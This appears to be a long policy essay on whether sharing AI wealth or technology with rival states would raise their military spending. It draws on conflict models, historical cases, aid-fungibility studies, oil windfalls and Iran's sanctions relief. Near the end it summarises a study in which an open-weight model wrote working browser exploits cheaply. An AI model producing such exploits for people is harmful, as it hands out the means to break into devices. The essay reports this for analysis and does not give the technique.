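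Suppose the rich country has 90, the poor country has 10, and war uses up everything spent on arms. In a war, the poor country would spend all 10 on arms and the rich country about 22. The poor country would have a 32 percent chance of winning the remaining 68, which is worth about 22 on average. That is more than the 10 it has, so it attacks. If the rich country first gives the poor country 15, the poor country has 25. A war would also be worth 25 to it, so it no longer gains by attacking. The rich country keeps 75, instead of the 47 or so it would average by fighting.

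If the war had happened anyway, the poor country would have spent the same 15 entirely on arms. A payment therefore pacifies a poor rival if it is large enough to make peace the better choice, and arms it otherwise. Paying somewhat less than 15 would have been the worst outcome for the rich country, because it would have funded some of the arms it then had to face.

Beviá and Corchón find that transfers can prevent war in a wide range of cases. If every combination of inequality and cost of war is equally likely, war occurs in about 39 percent of cases without transfers and about 5 percent with them. In the least favourable case, the poor country must start with at least 2.9 percent of the total, or buying peace costs the rich country more than fighting. When they vary how strongly arms spending affects the outcome, they also find cases in which war costs so little that no transfer can prevent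 it.

States have often bought peace, with mixed results. In 541 the Persians agreed not to attack Byzantine territory for five years in return for 5,000 pounds of gold from the emperor Justinian. The two empires also made an agreement called the "everlasting" peace, which lasted ten years.

The timing in Beviá and Corchón's model favors peace, because neither country can arm in secret while the other expects no war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos instead have each country choose its arms and decide on war at the same moment. If one country has disarmed because it expects peace, the other can build a few guns and seize everything that is not secure.

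With no secure output, whether the countries can keep the peace therefore depends on how much war would destroy. Suppose they have 100 between them and war would destroy 40 percent. A surprise attack would win 60, so each country would need at least 60 to prefer peace, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. If war would destroy 60 percent, an attack would win only 40. A rich country with 90 could then keep the peace by giving 30 to a rival with 10. That is twice the payment in the earlier example, but the rich country would still be much better off than after a war.

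Output security makes these conditions easier to meet. If half of all output is secure, and war damages secure and contested output alike, peace becomes possible once war would destroy a third of output. But security can also make the richer country less willing to pay, since it would lose less in a war. In this model, countries at peace have no weapons, which isn't true of any pair of great powers today. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report that their main results hold when countries start with some weapons, although the thresholds change.

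Money may also help a leader share civilian technology. Camacho and colleagues find that when output is moderately secure, a payment would in some cases persuade a laggard to accept technology it would otherwise refuse. Under some further conditions, the leader also gains, even after paying.

### Which kind of technology is general AI?

General AI is closest to the dual-use case, because it makes a country's engineers and administrators more productive whether they work on hospitals or missiles. A narrower product, such as software that reads medical scans, is closer to the civilian case. A leader might try to turn a dual-use share into a civilian one by limiting how the recipient can use it, but this works only if the limits hold.

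*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses how the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify dual-use technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and civilian life. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to check what a country is doing, and that access is more likely to reveal military secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper predicts that AI will be widely used across both the military and civilian society. For a leader, this means AI may be both dual-use in the model's sense and hard to monitor once shared.

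Military usefulness varies by degree between the model's pure types. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) studies taxes on exports of dual-use goods such as semiconductors and drones. In its simplest case, the best tax depends on a good's "military centrality", roughly how much military production relies on it, weighed against the economic distortions around it. A leader could rank AI shares in the same way, since an AI model that designs drones is much more useful to an army than one that translates novels.

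The low-technology trap does not describe the United States and China, because neither has close to eight times the other's capacity. For countries this close in capacity, the basic model implies that the leader gains from sharing even dual-use technology. This is a weak basis for policy, partly because the gain comes from the rival's civilian goods and depends on extra capacity being as useful for making those goods as for making weapons.

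Camacho and colleagues relax that last assumption in a version where butter, but not guns, also requires an input in fixed supply, so each addition of capacity produces less butter than the one before. Without this bottleneck, two equal countries with no secure output put half their capacity into guns. If doubling the capacity used for butter raises butter output by only about a fifth, they put four-fifths into guns. When the bottleneck is severe enough, the leader can lose by sharing its technology, however large or small its technological lead.

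This could matter a good deal for AI. If a country suddenly has abundant intellectual labour but not enough electricity or land to turn it into civilian goods, the country may find military work a better use of that labour. But weapons production has its own bottlenecks, and if they are just as tight, the result should weaken.

The model also covers only one period, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival could use civilian technology to grow rich now and arm later. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2022) uses two periods, and as in Powell's model, the winner of a war saves the cost of arming later. But war also ends trade between the two countries, and if that trade is valuable enough, peace can last even when war would do only moderate damage.

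War does no damage in the basic model of Camacho and colleagues. They note that if it damaged both secure and contested butter, countries would arm just as much and only their payoffs would fall. Damage would matter much more if the countries could choose peace, as it does when one side pays the other not to fight.

The simple guns-and-butter model also has no growth, so guns are pure waste for the world as a whole. *The Economics of War* (2026) adds a way for military spending to produce useful innovation. In its simulations, growth rises with military spending up to a point, then falls as arms crowd out civilian investment. If that is right, a recipient could spend part of an AI share on military research without slowing its economy, and the prospect of losing civilian growth would restrain it less than the simpler model suggests. The simulations use plausible parameter values, so they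 show that this can happen but not how often it does.

The model also leaves out third countries. In the dual-use case with 80 percent security, the leader and the laggard are both better off, but each has a third more guns, which is a worry for its neighbours. Civilian technology is better for neighbours that fear the laggard, because the laggard partly disarms, but those that fear the leader would still see its arsenal grow.

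## How closely has wealth tracked military strength?

Countries have differed widely in how much military force they get for their money, although in the simplest guns-and-butter models they all get the same amount. Some rich countries, such as nineteenth-century Britain, have kept small armies. Over longer periods, though, countries that grew richer than their rivals have often grown stronger too. Mearsheimer gives evidence for this in *Wealth and Power*, which is a reason to take the military potential of a share of AI income seriously even if the recipient has a small army today.

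### How the balance moved with wealth

Napoleon's France was the strongest state in Europe, and its defeat of Prussia in 1806 kept Prussia out of the great-power contest until 1813. By 1900 France needed allies to contain Germany. Mearsheimer attributes most of this reversal to wealth, which he measures for the period by weighting iron and steel production equally with energy consumption. On this measure France was well ahead of Prussia until the late 1860s, but by 1913 Germany was about three times as wealthy as France. Germany had industrialised faster, and its population had grown faster. In 1830 France had about 2.5 times as many people as Prussia. By 1913 Germany had about 1.7 times as many as France, partly because Bismarck had joined other German states to Prussia.

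The timing fits less well. Germany first overtook France in steel production in 1870, the year Prussia and its allies went to war with France and won. Its lead in steel can hardly explain the strength of the army that won.

Russia's army did more than any other to drive Napoleon from power, but Russia then industrialised much more slowly than its rivals. In the First World War, Germany sent only about a third of its forces east and still defeated Russia. Rifles were so scarce in 1915 that some Russian soldiers had to wait for others to fall to get one. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union industrialised rapidly in the 1930s, and by the start of the Second World War Germany was only modestly wealthier. Mearsheimer's production figures for the two wars reflect this change.

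| Weapons produced | Germany, 1914–17 | Russia, 1914–17 | Germany, 1941–45 | Soviet Union, 1941–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 47,300 | 3,500 | 76,200 | 102,600 |
| Machine guns | 280,000 | 28,000 | 1,048,500 | 1,437,900 |
| Rifles | 8,547,000 | 3,300,000 | 7,845,700 | 11,820,500 |

Russia made a tenth as many machine guns as Germany in the First World War, but the Soviet Union made over a third more than Germany in the Second World War. Much of the industrial growth behind this change took about ten years, which is fast for a whole economy but would still give a watchful rival time to respond.

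Before 1914 Russia also received foreign help that resembles a modern benefit-sharing payment. It could not afford enough railways in its western regions to move its army quickly to the German border, so its ally France subsidised them. Railways carry troops as well as grain, so a payment for infrastructure can strengthen an army even if it buys no weapons.

### Rich countries with small armies

Mearsheimer argues that military strength doesn't always match wealth because states differ in how much they spend on their militaries, how efficiently they spend that money, and which kinds of forces they buy.

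Britain differed from its rivals in how much it spent on its military and in what it bought. Between 1820 and 1890 it always held at least 45 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers. From 1840 to 1860 it held close to 70 percent, while France, its nearest competitor, held at most 16 percent. But Britain didn't need a large army to defend an island and would have struggled to land one on the continent, so it spent a larger share of its military budget on its navy than France or Germany did. In 1911 Kaiser Wilhelm told a British visitor that the few divisions Britain could send "could make no appreciable difference". The other great powers never formed a coalition to contain Britain, as they did against Napoleon and later against Germany.

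People outside Europe had more reason to worry. In 1850 Britain's economy was half the size of India's, but its income per person was four times as high, and its better weapons and organisation helped it dominate India. A country that receives AI income may likewise be a serious threat to its neighbours even if it is no threat to the leader.

The United States was also wealthy enough to be a great power by 1850, but it didn't begin building forces to match until 1898. It had little need to, because a small army was enough to defeat Mexico and Native American tribes, and the European powers could not easily send armies across the Atlantic. Almost fifty years of modest military spending did not prevent a build-up once American aims changed.

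Governments sometimes limit military spending for fear of damaging the economy on which their strength depends. British policymakers in the 1930s called the economy the "fourth arm of defence" and kept military budgets tight despite threats around the world. Allies also affect how much a country spends. The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its wealth on defence than the United States did during the Cold War, partly because its allies were poor and America's were rich. Japan had a larger economy than the Soviet Union by 1987, but the United States kept troops there and preferred that it stay militarily weak.

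These cases suggest that when a state spends a small share of its wealth on arms, the reason is more its circumstances than its character. The English Channel, for example, made a large army a poor investment for Britain. If AI makes it cheaper to strike across water, extra arms might become useful to a recipient that had no use for them before.

A state can also become dangerous without catching up in wealth. In the early Cold War, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan joined the United States to contain the Soviet Union, even though the United States was much richer. Christopher Layne, in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, reports Joshua Shifrinson's point that Soviet output never exceeded 40 percent of American output, though policymakers and scholars still regarded the Soviet Union as a superpower. Shifrinson suspects that a state can compete as a great power once its resources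 pass a certain threshold, but nobody has established where that threshold lies. If he is right, a payment matters most when it carries the recipient over the threshold, and a leading state cannot rely on its larger income for safety.

### More tanks from a smaller economy

Greater efficiency can outweigh an advantage in wealth. By late 1941 the German army had taken territory that held 63 percent of the Soviet Union's coal and 58 percent of its steelmaking capacity. In 1942 Germany had more than three times the Soviet Union's economic strength, and the two countries devoted similar shares of their income to the war. Yet the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks to Germany's 9,200, and 127,000 artillery pieces to Germany's 12,000.

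On these figures, the Soviet Union got roughly eight times as many tanks as Germany from each unit of wealth it put into the war. This exaggerates the difference in overall efficiency, because both sides also bought other things. Over the whole war, the Soviet Union made only about 1.3 times as many aircraft as Germany. Even so, the effect on the battlefield was substantial. The Soviet Union had 211 divisions to Germany's 199 when Germany invaded in June 1941, and 473 to 276 in January 1945.

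Mearsheimer concludes that the Soviet Union led in production because it had organised its economy much better for mass production. He rules out American aid, which made up only a small part of Soviet output, and Allied bombing, which did little damage until well after the Soviet lead appeared. A leader estimating what a rival could do with AI income might therefore misjudge the rival's efficiency more than its arming share, which is at least partly visible in budgets.

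### Measuring what is left over

Part of the gap between wealth and strength comes from how people measure wealth. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, counts food that peasants grow and eat themselves the same way as steel that a government could turn into guns. Russia's GDP kept level with Britain's for most of the century before 1914, though Britain had far more industry.

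The main alternative to GDP has been the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute, a think tank, objects in the same roundtable that CINC measures military capability only if large populations and steel decide modern wars.

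Michael Beckley's *Unrivaled* (2018), the subject of the roundtable, argues that GDP and similar measures overrate poor, populous countries because they count gross resources. A country has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use its output against a rival. Beckley therefore draws up a balance sheet of assets and liabilities and, for comparisons across many countries, uses a simpler stand-in:

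**net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person.**

The measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so it equals population times the square of GDP per person. Doubling a country's population doubles its score, while doubling everyone's income quadruples it. Britain in 1850 had half of India's GDP but four times its income per person, so it scores twice as high as India, whereas GDP alone would put India ahead.

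Income per person in this formula stands for the costs that a large, poor population imposes, and Layne notes that Beckley also uses it as a proxy for military efficiency. The result seems to Ashford a better rough guide to power than GDP or CINC. But she points out that it doesn't measure security costs, which are central to Beckley's argument. She also finds his more detailed accounts uneven, because they count China's domestic security costs but leave out the American National Guard and a fund that pays for American wars.

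Such measures often fail to predict who wins wars. By one common count, the materially weaker side has won about half of all wars in the modern era. Napoleon, for example, invaded Russia in 1812 with 449,000 front-line troops against 211,000, but weather, disease and a Russian strategy of retreat destroyed his army. However, counting wars understates the value of resources, because a country that is clearly outmatched usually gives way before the fighting starts. Wars tend to happen when the weaker side is more determined or has some other advantage.

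Beckley's formula is also misleading when applied directly to a transfer. Suppose a transfer raises a country's income by 10 percent while its population stays the same. GDP and GDP per person both rise by 10 percent, so the score, their product, rises by 21 percent. Some of that increase stands for better-run factories and a more skilled army, which the money has not created. The formula works, to the extent that it does, because countries have usually become rich by becoming productive.

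A more direct approach is to subtract the cost of keeping people alive from GDP. Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, call what remains "surplus domestic product". They found strong evidence that the distribution of this surplus among states helps explain how much those states arm, but mixed evidence when they used GDP instead. States seem to respond to what their rivals could spend, so there is reason to expect neighbours to watch a recipient's surplus as well as its total income.

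A foreign payment counts heavily on this measure because it brings no extra people to feed. A country that produces 100 and needs 70 to feed its people, keep order and run basic services has a surplus of 30. A payment of 5 raises its income by 5 percent but its surplus by a sixth. If the country had instead grown by adding people, most of the extra output would have gone to supporting them.

### Cheaper upkeep from AI

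AI could enlarge the surplus without any payment. Suppose the same country spends a tenth of its surplus of 30 on arms. If AI labour then cuts the cost of food, policing and services by a fifth, upkeep falls from 70 to 56 and the surplus rises to 44. The country still spends a tenth of its surplus on arms, but that amount grows by almost half, from 3 to 4.4. Total output is unchanged, so a rival that watched only GDP would miss the increase.

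How many resources AI frees for military use depends on which costs it lowers. Subsistence takes up little of a rich country's output, so cheaper food would free little. Health care, pensions and administration cost far more. But people might respond to cheaper services by asking for more of them, and a government that depends on their support might agree. Civilian spending would then absorb much of the saving.

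Policing may be different. *Unrivaled* counts internal security among the burdens that hold China back. A government that spends heavily on watching its own people could use AI to do the same work for less and move the savings to its armed forces. Few citizens would demand more surveillance instead. If so, AI would add most to the surplus of governments that spend the most on controlling their populations.

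AI may also weaken the limit that population sets on military strength. Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that countries as small as Israel (6 million people) or Sweden (8.9 million) could not become great powers because great powers need big armies. Over about 900 years European states put a growing share of their people into armies, but that share peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. As incomes rise, soldiers become more expensive relative to equipment, and states replace some of them with machines. If AI systems take over more of the work that soldiers do, a small but rich country might be able to field a serious force. It would still have few cities and little territory to fall back on.

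### Money without organisation

The main objection to this reasoning is that a lack of money rarely holds an army back. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz argues that a state can adopt a military innovation only if it can pay for the technology and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. A payment of AI income helps only with the first condition. On Horowitz's account, states that cannot afford an innovation look for alternatives such as alliances, and innovations that demand major reorganisation spread to fewer armies.

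Italy shows that spending alone does not make a military strong. In the mid-1930s its Fascist government spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States. But in 1938 Italy had only 2.8 percent of the world's manufacturing production, and it could not keep up with new military technology. It entered the war with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft and 3.5-ton tanks to face 20-ton tanks.

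In several hundred battles between 1898 and 1987, the side with the higher income per person generally inflicted more casualties for each one it suffered, even after allowing for the numbers of troops, tanks, aircraft and guns. Military spending per soldier no longer made a clear difference once the comparison included income per person and political conditions. Richer countries could train more often, maintain complicated equipment and draw on civilian engineers and managers. Many of the battles come from the two world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars, and the sample ends before precision weapons and cheap drones became common, so the exact relationship may not hold today.

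On this evidence, an army's skill depends partly on the economy around it, so a country that becomes more productive tends to get better organisation along with more money. A country that is simply given money doesn't tend to get the better organisation. It can buy aircraft, but many will stay on the ground if it lacks technicians and spare parts.

Copying a rival's weapons has also become a less reliable way to catch up. Germany built its own version of the British battleship *Dreadnought* within about three years, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Modern weapons are harder to copy because they depend on satellites, sensors and command networks, which a rival would also have to reproduce. In a 2019 article, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that China had not yet caught up militarily because of the limits of imitation, reverse engineering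 and cyber espionage.

But AI could ease some of these constraints, because it can supply skilled work as well as income. Poor armies are short of people who can plan supply routes, diagnose faults and analyse intelligence, and AI systems might do much of this work. In the roundtable on *Unrivaled*, Mauro Gilli himself warns that a technological revolution could make current sources of wealth and power obsolete. Evidence about how hard it was to catch up before AI could therefore be a poor guide.

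Other constraints seem harder to remove. It takes years to train officers. Rulers who fear a coup may purge capable commanders, promote loyal ones and restrict communication between units, and better software would not remove their reasons for doing so. In the battle records, armies did worse when their countries had more recent coups than their opponents' countries. A ruler might use AI to replace officers he distrusts, but he would then have to trust whoever controls the AI.

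*Engines of Power* (2021) treats AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology that can transform armed forces. The military benefits of such a technology might arrive slowly. An army that buys electric equipment also needs generators, technicians and new procedures, which a country can provide more easily if its factories already run on electricity. If AI follows the same path, a recipient that uses it throughout its economy would gradually build the skills its army needs, while one that only collects the income would not. A leader that shares AI access instead of cash may therefore strengthen its rival more in the long run, even if the rival's defence budget barely changes at first.

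## Do governments spend windfalls and transfers on arms?

A country that only collects AI income may be slow to build a skilled army, but its government can increase the military budget within a year. A leading state worried about this might pay in food, medicine or school equipment instead of cash. That gives less protection than it seems to, because the recipient would probably have bought some of those things anyway and can spend the money it saves on arms.

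### A gift of food and medicine

Aid is fungible when giving it for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. Suppose a government has 100 to spend and puts 90 into civilian needs and 10 into arms. It then receives 20 in food and medicine. If it leaves its own budget alone, civilian needs get 110 and arms stay at 10. If it treats the gift as cash and keeps to its usual proportions, it cuts its own civilian spending from 90 to 88, and arms rise to 12. If it cuts its own civilian spending by the full 20, civilian needs still get 90 in total, but the government pays only 70 of that and could spend up to 30 on arms.

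The gift raises arms spending by zero, 10 percent or 100 percent of its value, depending on which of these the government does. In every case, the donor's auditors would find that all the medicine reached the clinics. Telling the cases apart would require comparing the recipient's own budget with what it would have spent without the gift, which nobody can observe.

This kind of substitution is limited because a government can redirect only money it was already spending. If it had spent only 5 on food and medicine, the gift would free 5 directly, and arms spending could rise to 15. To free more, the government would have to cut other civilian services.

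Governments do withdraw their own money when aid arrives. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites an estimate by the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they receive. For Uganda the cut was $0.57. Uganda's military spending rose at the same time, but Kono and Montinola acknowledge in *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (2013) that nobody knows where the savings went. The timing alone is weak evidence that they went to the military. Research on whether military budgets grow at the expense of health and education is inconclusive, according to a review by Levy and Elveren in *In Defence of Social Security Against National Security* (2025).

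### What states ordinarily spend

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that world military spending was 2.5 percent of GDP in 2025. Regional averages ranged from 1.2 percent in the Americas to 3.8 percent in the Middle East (SIPRI 2026). In some countries the share has changed greatly within a decade, mostly because of war or the fear of it.

| Country | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Real change in spending, 2016–25 |
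|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
| Iran | 2.8% | 2.1% | −1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% | +12% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | +207% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% | +120% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% |

China's military spending grew by 62 percent over the decade because its economy grew. The share of output it spent on its military was the same at the end of the decade as at the start, so a rival that looked only at that share would have missed the increase.

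Poland's economy grew too, but the share of output it spent on its military more than doubled. The figures in the table imply that Polish output rose by about 30 percent and that the extra military spending equalled about 13 percent of the extra output, compared with 1.7 percent for China. Poland would probably have armed after Russia invaded Ukraine even if its economy had not grown, so fear of Russia explains the 13 percent better than growth does.

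For a payment that goes straight to a government, the military's share of government spending is a better starting point than its share of GDP. The military's share of government spending averaged 6.9 percent worldwide in 2025, but was 20 percent in Russia, 25 percent in Algeria and 63 percent in Ukraine.

Ukraine's partners also gave it $52.2 billion in 2025 to support its state budget. Such money can pay teachers and pensioners while the government spends its own tax revenue on the war. Here fungibility suits the donors, who want Ukraine to be able to fight.

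### Does aid leak into military budgets?

In an early study, *Military Expenditure*, Collier and Hoeffler (2002) compared 161 countries between 1960 and 1999 and found no relationship between aid and the share of GDP spent on the military. In *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, Collier (2006) attributed this to donor pressure, reasoning that governments would otherwise have spent some of the money freed by aid on arms.

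But donors may cut aid to a government that is arming, which would hide any aid spent on arms. They may also send more to an ally at war, which would make aid seem to raise military spending even if it did not. Economists try to avoid this problem with an instrument, something that changes how much aid a country receives and affects its military budget only through that aid.

Collier and Hoeffler reversed their earlier conclusion in *Unintended Consequences* (2007), where they used each recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the five largest donors as an instrument for aid. They found that extra aid worth one percent of GDP raised military spending by about 3.3 percent. For a country that spent 3.4 percent of GDP on its military, the average in their earlier study, that is about 0.11 percent of GDP, or 11 cents for each dollar of aid.

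Civitas' *How foreign aid exacerbates instability around the world* (2014) cites the same research as finding that just over 11 percent of aid leaks into military budgets, and that aid pays for 40 percent of African military spending. Both figures can be true, because a small share of a large amount of aid can cover much of a small military budget.

Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt that this estimate is causal. A country close to a major donor may keep a smaller army because it expects the donor to protect it, so closeness could affect military spending directly as well as through aid. Their instrument instead uses politics within donor countries. Governments with many parties tend to spend more, including on aid, because each party wants money for its own projects. When a donor's coalition becomes more fragmented, aid to its regular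 recipients rises more than aid to its occasional ones, for reasons that have little to do with either group's armies.

Langlotz and Potrafke studied 124 aid recipients between 1975 and 2012 and estimate that each dollar of aid raised military spending by between 5 and 24 cents. This result depends on one country, Liberia, which in 1994, during a civil war, received aid worth 27 percent of its GDP and spent about 30 percent of GDP on its military. Without Liberia, the estimates are still positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is the most careful of the aid studies, and it gives no good reason to think the typical recipient diverts much aid to its military.

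Some governments do seem to spend aid on arms. Even with Liberia excluded, aid raised military spending in countries that depended heavily on it, most clearly where aid exceeded everything the government spent on running its services. There was weaker evidence of the same effect in countries at war. Tian and Lopes da Silva looked at 93 recipients between 2008 and 2017 and concluded that in low-income states, armed conflict explained much of the tendency for aid and military spending to rise together. A war can increase both without any aid being diverted, since it creates refugees as well as a need for weapons. But a government at war also has the strongest motive to divert aid.

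Who gives the aid may also matter. In the same data, aid from donors such as France, Germany and Japan raised military spending by 26 to 98 cents per dollar of aid in the year it arrived. Aid from the United States, Britain and the Scandinavian countries had no such effect. This may be because the second group sends more of its aid through charities and international organisations, which the recipient's treasury does not control. However, the difference was no longer clear when Langlotz and Potrafke sorted donors by how much aid they sent this way.

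### Autocracies and oil

Kono and Montinola argue that the effect of aid on arms varies because rulers need different things to stay in power. Aid lets an autocrat restrict civil liberties, but doing so requires soldiers. An elected leader gains less from a larger army and has to answer to voters who would prefer clinics. This account fits data from 109 countries between 1960 and 2004, in which aid raised military spending in autocracies but not in democracies. Langlotz and Potrafke tested the idea with three measures of political institutions and could not confirm it.

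Oil offers a better test for AI income, because no donor watches how a government spends it. But oil wealth is not random either, since companies may avoid drilling in countries that seem likely to go to war. *Oil and Conflict* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013) addresses this problem by using the fact that, among countries where companies drill, chance plays a large part in which ones find oil. Discoveries did not make coups or civil wars more likely, but they increased military spending in countries that were not democracies.

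This is the strongest evidence that windfalls cause some kinds of government to arm. It also supports Kono and Montinola's view of autocracies, though the aid data do not clearly support it. A likely reason for the difference, which Collier gave, is that donors restrain governments in a way that oil buyers do not. If so, AI income paid without conditions would have effects more like those of oil than aid.

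In an earlier version of the study (2010), Cotet and Tsui suggest that oil-rich autocracies spend the money to deter challengers at home. If so, neighbours face less of a threat than one would expect from the budget, because riot police and palace guards are of little use in an invasion. Some of the spending may buy only loyalty. Collier and Hoeffler mention that Nigeria's navy came to have more admirals than ships under military rule. But rulers can also please their generals by buying aircraft and missiles, which do worry neighbours.

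Military budgets can fall again when the income falls. *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity*, which covers 67 states in conflict between 1989 and 2019, finds that military spending is lower when oil prices are low. A leader that can suspend its payments might therefore slow a recipient's build-up, though the recipient would keep the weapons it had already bought.

### Fear compared with income

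The table uses estimates from Collier and Hoeffler's 2002 study to compare income with other influences on military spending. Each estimate is the amount a change adds to the share of GDP that a country spends on its military when the other factors stay the same.

| Change in a country's situation | Addition to military share of GDP |
|---|---|
| War with another country | 2.5 points |
| Dictatorship instead of full democracy | 2.0 points |
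| Civil war | 1.8 points |
| An earlier war with another country, since 1945 | 1.3 points |
| Neighbours spend one point more of their GDP | 0.6 points |
| Income per person doubles | 0.6 points |

By these estimates, income per person would have to rise about fifteenfold to raise the military share as much as a war does. Fear and type of government therefore explain a country's willingness to arm far better than income does. Caruso and Xiang's *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending* reviews studies that broadly agree, finding that long-running rivalries raise military spending and that democracies spend less than other states.

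A country's neighbours, however, face its forces, not the share of GDP it spends on them. If a country that spends 3.4 percent of its output on arms doubles its income per person, the estimate implies that this share rises to about 4 percent. Its military budget grows to almost two and a half times its original size, and about 4.7 cents of each extra dollar goes to arms.

Collier and Hoeffler suggest that richer states arm more because they are better at taxing and borrowing. A payment gives a government money it didn't have to raise in taxes, so it might lead the government to arm more without the years of development that usually come first. The evidence on income is mixed, though. Langlotz and Potrafke cite a study of developing countries in which richer ones spent a smaller share on their militaries.

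None of the estimates in the table comes from anything like an experiment. Countries that expect a war may arm first, and neighbours may spend similar amounts because they fear the same enemy or copy each other. Still, the figure for neighbours gives a rough idea of how one country's windfall could raise military spending across a region. If one of two neighbours uses a windfall to add one point of GDP to its military spending, and each then responds to the other as the table suggests, the recipient's spending ends up about 1.6 points higher and its neighbour's almost one point higher. If both receive windfalls and each initially adds one point, both end up about 2.5 points higher.

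### Iran after the nuclear agreement

The best-known debate about money released to a rival concerns Iran. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, which gave it access to money frozen abroad and let it sell more oil. Opponents of the deal in the United States said the money would pay for missiles and foreign militias, while supporters expected most of it to go to Iran's damaged economy. The relief began in January 2016, and the United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018.

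Iran's official military budget shows no lasting build-up. SIPRI puts it at 2.8 percent of GDP in 2016, the first year of sanctions relief, and at 2.1 percent, or $7.4 billion, in 2025. After inflation, Iran spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2016. But that period includes both the relief and the return of American sanctions, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The official budget also omits some of the spending on the weapons that most concerned Iran's rivals. SIPRI notes that Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside the budget, often from oil revenue. Sanctions relief increases oil revenue, so the money it released was most likely to reach the arms industry through spending that official figures leave out.

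Iran's 2025 budget shows that total military spending can be misleading. The total fell by 5.6 percent after inflation, in a year when Iran fought a 12-day war with Israel. But the budget raised the allocation for a company that makes drones and military aircraft by about 6 percent after inflation, and for the organisation that makes ballistic missiles by about 1 percent. Before adjusting for inflation of 42 percent, the increases were 50 percent and 44 percent. SIPRI thinks these allocations were probably a small part of what Iran spent on weapons.

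Even complete accounts would not show what happened to the released money. Even if Iran spent it all on food imports, it could still have moved other revenue to missiles, as in the example of the gift of medicine. To measure the effect, an analyst would need figures from before the relief, including off-budget spending, and a credible estimate of what Iran would have spent if sanctions had continued. Without these, the case supports neither the claim that the deal paid for a military build-up nor the claim that the money was harmless. A leader that wanted to know a rival's arming share would need access to figures like these before making the first payment.

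### When the windfall is very large

Most of this evidence comes from small changes in income. In Langlotz and Potrafke's data, aid rose by at least one percent of the recipient's GDP in only about 14 percent of cases, and the average yearly change was 0.1 percent of GDP. A share of AI wealth could be worth 20 percent of the recipient's GDP every year. There are reasons to expect the share spent on arms to be either lower or higher for a windfall that large.

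The share of AI wealth that governments spend on arms could be lower because armies can only absorb so much money at once. Saudi Arabia has had enormous oil income for decades, yet even in 2016 it spent less than a tenth of its economic output on its military, and that share has fallen since. Large payments in kind could also exceed what the government had been spending on the same goods, which would limit how much of its own money it could move to arms.

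The share spent on arms could be higher with a very large windfall, because scarcity is part of what restrains military budgets. One common explanation for why democracies spend less on their militaries is that other groups compete with the army for the same money. A very large windfall weakens that competition, since the government can pay for both hospitals and missiles. The aid results also suggest this, because the clearest effects appeared where aid was largest relative to the government's own spending. Leaving out Liberia makes sense in a study of typical recipients, but it was one of the few countries to receive transfers on the scale that an AI share might reach. Its civil war makes it impossible to tell how much the size of the transfers mattered.

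Oil exporters are the closest existing parallel. Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, Oman and Kuwait, all large oil or gas exporters, were among the ten countries that spent the largest shares of GDP on their militaries in 2025. They spent between 4.7 and 8.8 percent, about two to four times the world average. Oil does not account for the whole difference, because Russia was at war and several of the others have hostile neighbours. But the figures suggest that countries with large, lasting windfalls can spend a much smaller share of GDP on their militaries than Ukraine does, at least when they are not fighting for survival.

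Even a modest arming share would matter at this scale. Suppose a country with a $1 trillion economy spends $25 billion a year on its military and begins to receive $200 billion a year in AI income. If it spends 2.5 percent of the new money on arms, its military budget grows by a fifth. At 11 percent, Collier and Hoeffler's estimate of the share of aid that leaks into military spending, the budget nearly doubles. At 24 percent, the highest of Langlotz and Potrafke's estimates with Liberia included, it nearly triples. In that last case, with an offset cost of 1, the leader would have to gain at least $48 billion a year from the deal to afford the response, under the arming-share inequality.

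## What could a recipient do with money, model access, computing power or research capacity?

A government that puts an extra $48 billion a year into its military still needs factories or a foreign seller to get warships and missiles, and trained crews to operate them. Software for breaking into computers requires much less. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a device. The model produced working exploits for six versions of the Firefox web browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

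At that price, almost any state can afford some cyber capability without a share of anyone's AI income. Cash matters more for buying things that are still expensive, such as satellites, submarines and large data centers. The giver may not see what the money buys, as with Iran's off-budget missile spending, and can stop only later payments.

Finished goods such as medicines have little direct military use beyond treating soldiers. They strengthen an army mainly by letting the recipient spend on it the money that would otherwise have bought those goods, and the giver cannot observe this shift. The giver can stop future deliveries, but only by leaving patients without treatment.

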